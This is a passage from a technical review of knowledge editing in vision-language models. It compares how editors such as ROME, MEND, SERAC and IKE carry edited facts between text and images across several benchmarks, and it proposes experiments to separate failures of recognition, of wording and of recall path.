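A gate compares each question with the stored edits to determine whether ROSE uses the edited copy. Reliability after 1,000 edits was 78.71% without the projection. Removing the gate reduced image locality from 88.39% to 25.97%, so ROSE's good locality depends heavily on when an edit is applied, not just on changing the right weights.

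Edits can also score well on reliability but generalize poorly. Li and colleagues made edits with M-ORE, a recent VLM editor, and looked only at those that succeeded on the original question. Of these, 28.6% failed on reworded questions or altered pictures, 7.2% changed unrelated answers, 2.0% did both, and the remaining 62.2% did neither. The exact shares depend on the researchers' choice of thresholds.

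The editor ScopeEdit lets an edit spread across text and image only when the keys for the picture and the question point in similar directions and have similar strength. After 100 edits of LLaVA-1.5-7B on E-VQA, ScopeEdit had higher text generality than LiveEdit (96.05% against 91.39%) but lower image locality (91.39% against 95.27%).

*Beyond Binary Edits* trains an edit on slightly altered versions of the input to improve generality. After 100 edits of BLIP2-OPT on E-VQA, this raised the generality of WISE, a method for making long series of edits to language models, from 34.90% to 50.90%. But image locality, the share of answers to unrelated questions about pictures that stay the same, fell from 7.33% to 3.38%.

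The paper reports a text locality of 88.76% for WISE after those 100 edits. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) tested WISE on the same model and task and reports that text locality fell to nearly zero within ten edits. It also found that UniKE's reliability dropped from 90.28% after five edits to 86.52% after ten. The conflicting results for WISE are another reason to compare editors only within a single study.

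### The best layer depends on the editor

Researchers have successfully edited LLaVA models with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers at very different depths.

| Editor | What it changes | Where |
|---|---|---|
| MultEdit | MLP output matrix | Layer 2 |
| DualEdit | Vectors at text and image tokens | Layers 16 and 19 |
| ROSE | Copy of the MLP output matrix | Layer 26 |
| ScopeEdit | MLP output matrices and the projection from the vision encoder | Last seven layers and the projection |

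MultEdit and ROSE contrast most clearly because they change the same kind of matrix. Using MultEdit, Basu and colleagues found that editing early layers worked best and concluded that LLaVA stores facts there. Using ROSE, Song and colleagues found that editing layers 1 to 10 harmed performance while editing layer 26 worked well, and concluded that factual knowledge is concentrated in the middle to late layers.

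The difference may come from how each editor works. MultEdit takes its key only from the pointing phrase, so it must act before the answer position reads from that phrase. ROSE's edited matrix processes every token, including the answer position, so it can change the answer directly in a late layer. ROSE's gate must also recognize related questions, which may be easier with the more developed vectors of later layers. Song and colleagues also judged layers by an average that includes locality, whereas Basu and colleagues compared them by the probability of the new answer.

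To compare the layers fairly, an experimenter could run MultEdit's update at every layer, taking keys in turn from the pointing phrase, the image tokens and the answer position. If the best layer changed with the choice of token, it would reflect the path information takes to the answer, and the depth of a successful edit would be poor evidence of where the model stores the fact.

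## Whether an edited fact holds in both text and images

Knowledge editing can also test whether a VLM uses the same stored facts for pictures and names. For example, a researcher could edit the model through text alone so that it completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Denver", then show it a photograph of the tower and ask, "In which city is this building?"

- If a pictured entity uses the same stored facts as its name, the model identifies the tower, reaches the edited association and answers "Denver".
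- If a pictured entity bypasses those facts, the model answers "Seattle", even though it answers "Denver" when the question names the tower.

A model that answers "Denver" after the edit may have learned to give that answer to any question about a building's city, so the answer does not prove that text and images share the same recall. Asking the model about a photograph of the CN Tower would test this, since it should still answer "Toronto".

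A failure to answer "Denver" can have several causes:

- Missed recognition: the model takes the Space Needle for some other tower, so the edited fact never comes into play.
- Dependence on wording: the edit works only for sentences close to the one the editor used, and would also fail for "Where would I find the Space Needle?"
- A different recall path: the model recognizes the tower and the edit survives rewording, but the photograph draws on weights that the edit left alone, or the tower's identity reaches the edited layer too late.

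Only a different recall path would show that pictures bypass the facts stored for names.

### Editing the picture, the fact or both

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, split what a VLM knows about a picture into two parts that combine:

$$(i, e) \times_{e=s} (s, r, o) = (i, r, o)$$

Here $i$ is an image, $e$ is the entity it shows, and $(s, r, o)$ is a fact linking a subject to an object through a relation. For the Space Needle, $(i, e)$ stands for recognizing the tower, $(s, r, o)$ for knowing that the Space Needle is in Seattle, and $(i, r, o)$ for answering "Seattle" from the photograph. The benchmark has a type of edit for each, and a consistency test that checks whether the change carries over.

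| Edit | Test items | Example of the edit | Consistency test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to entity | 920 | The photograph now shows the "CN Tower" | Asked for the city of the pictured building, the model should answer "Toronto" |
| Entity to fact | 982 | The Space Needle is now in "Denver" | Asked with the photograph, the model should answer "Denver" |
| Combined | 982 | Asked with the photograph, the model now answers "Denver" | Asked by name, the model should answer "Denver" |

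A combined edit is ambiguous because a new answer could mean either that the tower has moved or that the picture shows a different tower. The benchmark therefore includes a generated reason that makes clear the fact has changed.

Zhang and colleagues kept an item only if the models correctly answered a question naming the entity when shown a black image, recognized the entity in a photograph, and answered the question from the photograph. This rules out missed recognition as a cause of failure, at least before the edit. They tested InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, both with 7-billion-parameter backbones. The table gives consistency in percent, with InstructBLIP first in each cell.

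| Editor | Fact edited by name, asked with photograph | Fact edited with photograph, asked by name | Photograph relabeled, asked for a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 90.4, 91.2 | 86.5, 84.3 | 9.1, 8.7 |
| SERAC | 90.4, 91.2 | 86.5, 84.3 | 9.1, 8.7 |
| Fine-tuning the adapter | 87.6, 31.7 | 76.4, 24.1 | 38.1, 16.7 |
| IKE | 73.7, 21.2 | 48.2, 21.5 | 49.1, 60.6 |
| MEND on the language model | 55.9, 3.3 | 50.5, 6.7 | 9.5, 4.5 |

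After a text edit, fine-tuning the last layer left only 4.0% of unrelated answers correct in InstructBLIP and 2.0% in MiniGPT-v2. Its apparent success at carrying facts between text and images in both directions may therefore be misleading, since a model that answers "Denver" to nearly everything passes both tests that expect "Denver". SERAC matches fine-tuning exactly on these tests because it answers them with a separate copy of the model whose language part has been fine-tuned. Its classifier raises locality, the share of unrelated answers left correct, to about 90%, but doesn't change how that copy answers.

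This version of the relabeling test is harder to pass because the expected answer ("Toronto") differs from the edited one ("CN Tower"). Fine-tuning the last layer scored only about 9% on it, although the edit itself succeeded at least 95% of the time.

In InstructBLIP, a text edit made by fine-tuning the last layer held for 79.6% of reworded questions and 90.4% of questions that used a photograph instead of the entity's name. The photograph questions kept the original wording except for the name, which became a phrase such as "the building in the picture". The higher rate with photographs suggests that the edit depended more on the wording of the question than on the entity.

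Edits to MiniGPT-v2 could pass in another way without changing a fact. Edits that fine-tuned the adapter on a text question succeeded 98.8% of the time and held for 97.7% of rewordings, but consistency was only 31.7%. The text questions came with a black image, so the adapter had probably learned to turn that image into vectors that produce the new answer.

### Pictures that keep their old identity

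The low relabeling scores leave open what the model now takes the picture to show. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Entity Identity Confusion in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, tested this by editing models to give a new name for a pictured person. In their running example, an edit makes a model call a photograph of Joe Biden "Donald Trump". They then asked three kinds of question:

- A text-only question about the original person, such as Biden's full name. The answer "Trump" would mean that the edit has spread from the photograph to the name "Biden".
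- A question about the photograph whose answer is a fact about Biden, such as his university. A correct answer for Biden would mean that the model still recognizes him.
- A question about the photograph whose answer is a fact about Trump. A correct answer for Trump would mean that the new identity supports recall.

The results for LLaVA-1.5, in percent, were:

| Editor | New name given for the photograph | New name given for the old person, in text | Old person's facts, from the photograph | New person's facts, from the photograph |
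|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning the language model | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning the vision side | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 |
| MEND | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 66.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |

The unedited model already scores between 26% and 40% on answers it has no reason to give, so the scoring is probably lenient. The changes from the top row are therefore more informative than the scores.

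After a MEND edit, LLaVA labeled the photograph "Trump" but gave Biden's facts as often as before. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model still recognizes Biden and has only learned to attach Trump's name to him. This is some evidence for shared recall, because an edit made with a photograph changed the model's answers about the person in text.

The photograph question and the text question both ask for a full name, though, so the edit may have taught the model to answer "Trump" to questions worded that way. This is unlikely for MEND, which preserved 86.8% of answers about visually similar entities, but it is a real possibility for fine-tuning the language model, which preserved only 24.3%.

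Like edits to image vectors, fine-tuning the vision side left text-only answers unchanged. It weakened the old identity and strengthened the new one, but it also changed most answers about similar pictures.

### From a text edit to a photograph

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction most directly in *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?*. They edited a fact through text and then asked about a picture of the subject. In their example, they changed the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson, then showed the model a picture of the book and asked who wrote "the book in the image". For comparison, they also edited and tested with text only, and with pictures only.

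The benchmark's 1,324 test items combine pictures from Google with text facts from MQuAKE, a dataset that MC-MKE also used. The table gives the share of edits that produced the new answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Stability is the share of correct answers to the same question about a different subject of the same type, such as another book.

| Editor | Text edit, text question | Text edit, picture question | Picture edit, picture question | Stability after text edit, picture question |
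|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 100.0 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 97.8 | 46.1 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 50.7 | 14.4 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | not tested | 57.9 |

We can learn little about recall from most of these editors. IKE states the new fact in the prompt, so the model can copy it without recalling it from its weights. Fine-tuning changes only the last layer, after any recall has taken place. SERAC's transfer depends largely on whether its classifier, here trained on text, detects that a question about an image concerns the edit. In MC-MKE, where the classifier was trained on multimodal data, SERAC reached about 90%.

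ROME's edit depends on the key at the last token of the entity's name, which is missing when a question shows a picture instead. The edit would still carry over if the picture produced a similar key at the edited layer, but it did so only 30.6% of the time. *Supplementary Material for Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (2025) reports similar results for BLIP2-OPT (90.8% in text, 27.0% with pictures) and MiniGPT-4 (98.4% in text, 29.8% with pictures).

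This drop may occur because the models failed to recognize some of the pictured subjects. Fang and colleagues describe no check for this, and LLaVA-1.5-7B recognized few of the entities in PopVQA. Dependence on wording doesn't explain the drop, because ROME's edits to LLaVA held for 95.6% of rewordings in text. Some of the successes are also doubtful, because a book cover, like a logo, often shows the name, which the model could have read.

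They did not test whether edits made with images hold in text, a direction they consider impractical because text data is much more plentiful. The combined edits in MC-MKE are the closest substitute for such a test.

### Shared neurons and successful transfer

To explain why some edits transfer, Fang and colleagues looked for the MLP neurons behind each answer. They scored each neuron with integrated gradients, raising its activation from zero to its normal value in ten steps, and counted those above a threshold as important. They then measured how many of the neurons that matter for the picture question also matter for the named one:

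$$M_1 = \frac{|N_{SO} \cap N_{IO}|}{|N_{IO}|}$$

$N_{IO}$ is the set of important neurons for a question such as "Who is the author of the book in the image?", and $N_{SO}$ is the set for the same question with the book's title. If 20 neurons were important for the image question and four of them were also important for the question with the title, the overlap would be 0.2.

ROME's edits carried over to pictures in 75.7% of cases where the neurons used for the picture and the name had an overlap of at least 0.15, but in only 1.5% of cases where the overlap was 0.05 or less. Shared recall predicts this difference, since an edit to the name's fact changes the answer about the picture mainly when both use the same neurons.

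The link between neuron overlap and transfer is uncertain for two reasons. If the model failed to recognize a book, the image would also activate different neurons, so the low-overlap group may contain many recognition failures. It is also unclear whether the team measured overlap before or after the edit. If they measured it afterwards, a successful transfer could have raised the overlap, because both questions would then lead to the same new answer.

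Fine-tuning succeeded in over 99% of cases in both groups. Afterward, at most about 3% of the neurons used to identify the picture also mattered for answering the factual question. Fang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning links the wording of the question directly to the new answer and bypasses the picture. This also explains fine-tuning's poor stability, because the model answers "William Gibson" to "Who is the author of the book in the image?" whichever book the picture shows.

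### Learning the name of a cultural concept

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 1,090 cultural concepts, such as dishes, festivals and instruments, with 3,216 images. They focused on types of things rather than individual entities, so the model must recognize any nadaswaram (a wind instrument), not one particular object.

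Before any edit, the models knew far more about these concepts by name than from pictures. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Describes the concept from its name | Recognizes it in a picture | Factual questions, named | Factual questions, pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 60.9 | 25.7 | 38.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4 | 36.3 | 47.1 | 28.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 82.8 | 43.1 | 52.2 | 33.7 |
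| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 | 67.7 | 40.2 |

Larger models improved mostly in text. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scored 21 points higher than the 4-billion-parameter version at describing concepts, but less than two points higher at recognizing them. Describing a concept correctly was only weakly correlated with recognizing it (0.16 to 0.37). Much of the gap on factual questions must come from missed recognition, since even GPT-5.2 recognized fewer than half of the concepts.

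Nikandrou and colleagues then used edits to correct the recognition errors of Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma-3-12B. Almost all the editing methods taught the model the right name for the picture more than 80% of the time, and usually more than 95%. But the edited models scored between 7.6% and 28.1% on factual questions about the concept asked with the same picture. They scored similarly low on text-only questions about how the concept looks.

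The edit changed only 12% to 15% of the sampled answers to the picture questions. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it corrected about as many answers (23) as it damaged (29). Learning the new name therefore rarely led the model to recall the facts that go with it, which agrees with the relabeling results in MC-MKE.

The scores probably overstate the failure. A model can't recall a fact it never learned, and even Gemma-3-12B answered only 43.1% of the factual questions across the whole set when asked by name. The concepts it failed to recognize are probably ones it knows less about. The text-only test is also strange, because learning the name of a pictured instrument shouldn't much change how a model describes that instrument in words.

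Nikandrou and colleagues suggest late recognition as one explanation. Most of the editing methods change the second half of the language model, so a corrected name may appear after the layers that recall facts. Fine-tuning the module that connects the vision encoder to the language model makes the edit before those layers, and it scored 2 to 5 points higher on the picture questions than fine-tuning the last layer. If late recognition were the main obstacle, this should have helped more, unless the model still needed many layers to identify the entity from the changed image tokens.

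### Whether a model draws the edited fact

Unified multimodal models generate images as well as text, so researchers can also test an edit in the other direction, from a name to a picture. For example, after an edit makes such a model output text saying that apples are blue, they can prompt it to draw an apple and check whether the apple is blue.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, tested this with 2,971 edits to three models: Ovis-U1, BLIP3o-4B and OmniGen2. They edited the middle MLP layers through text and then requested an image with a prompt that didn't reveal the new fact. Another VLM judged whether the image showed it. (Their benchmark is called UniKE, but it is unrelated to the editor of that name.)

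The best result for images was 18.5%, from BLIP3o-4B with an editor that changed 76.3% of its text answers. Image results improved for every combination of model and editor when the models first wrote out what they knew about the subject. With the same editor, Ovis-U1's image result rose from 9.7% to 28.3%, although the new fact appeared in 72.2% of its text answers and 53.6% of its written reasoning.

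Prompt wording explains part of the loss. For edits to attributes such as color, the share of correct text answers fell by about 70% when the prompt put the object in a realistic scene, even though it still named the object and the attribute. Accuracy in the written reasoning fell by only about a tenth. Many of the edits were therefore still in the weights, but the new prompts failed to elicit them.

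The rest of the loss occurs on the way to the image generator. In all three models, a language model encodes the prompt and passes its output to a separate network that draws the image. Gao and colleagues measured how far the edit moved this output, using one minus the cosine similarity. In Ovis-U1, the shift at the generator's input was only 0.018 without reasoning and 0.154 with it.

This experiment can't show how models answer questions about pictures, because the prompt names the apple and the model has nothing to recognize. Image prompts also lack the relation words, such as "color", that guide extraction in text, so the model may never extract the edited color from the apple's token in a usable form. Having the model write the fact down first would solve that problem, which is consistent with the gains from reasoning.

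### Training in one form and testing in the other

In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to learn the names of 100 invented people from either photographs or written descriptions, then tested them with the other format. The names transferred in both directions, but accuracy dropped sharply. The drop was smaller from photographs to text. Models with 12 and 27 billion parameters learned more than the 4-billion-parameter model but lost about the same share when the format changed. Adding generated pairs of pictures and captions that resembled the training data reduced the drop, but adding ordinary captioned photographs did not.

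*MMKU-Bench* (2026) reports a seemingly opposite result, that updates to existing knowledge transfer better from text to pictures than from pictures to text. The tasks differ, because Wen and colleagues taught new names, which had no old answers to displace. An update made with a picture may leave the old fact in place under the entity's name.

Training a model to draw things can also change its answers in text. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) trained unified models on examples that mix images and text, then tested them with text-only questions. Accuracy averaged 26.86%, compared with 13.71% when the training ignored errors in the images. The models could therefore use some of what they learned from drawing to answer in text, though they still got most questions wrong.

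### Which studies can separate the causes

| Study | Missed recognition | Dependence on wording | Different recall path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Filtered out before the edit | Tested by rewording | Hidden, because the editors that transfer well change almost every answer or rely on a fine-tuned copy |
| Wu and colleagues | Tested through facts about the old person | Tested by rewording | Partly visible in how edits spread from photograph to name |
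| Fang and colleagues | Not checked | Largely ruled out for ROME | Suggested by neuron overlap |
| Nikandrou and colleagues | Corrected by the edit | Tested by rewording | Mixed with facts the model never learned |
| Gao and colleagues | Doesn't arise | Tested with new scenes | Measured only for drawing |

No study isolates a different recall path for images. The closest test would apply MC-MKE's filters to edits made with ROME, which MC-MKE did not include. An experimenter would edit a fact through text and keep only the cases in which the model still names the pictured tower, gives the new city when the text question is reworded, and still places the CN Tower in Toronto. If the model still answered "Seattle" from the photograph, it would be recalling the old fact by a route that the edit had missed.

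Repeating the edit at later layers could help show whether transfer fails because the model recognizes the entity late or because it uses separate neurons for text and images. If transfer improved at layers just after the model identifies the tower, late recognition would be the likelier cause. Transfer should also depend on the model. ROME edits transferred poorly in BLIP2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, but Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5-VL have an early site, absent in LLaVA, at the image tokens. If that site holds the same facts as the early layers do for names, a text edit should carry over to pictures much more often in those two models.
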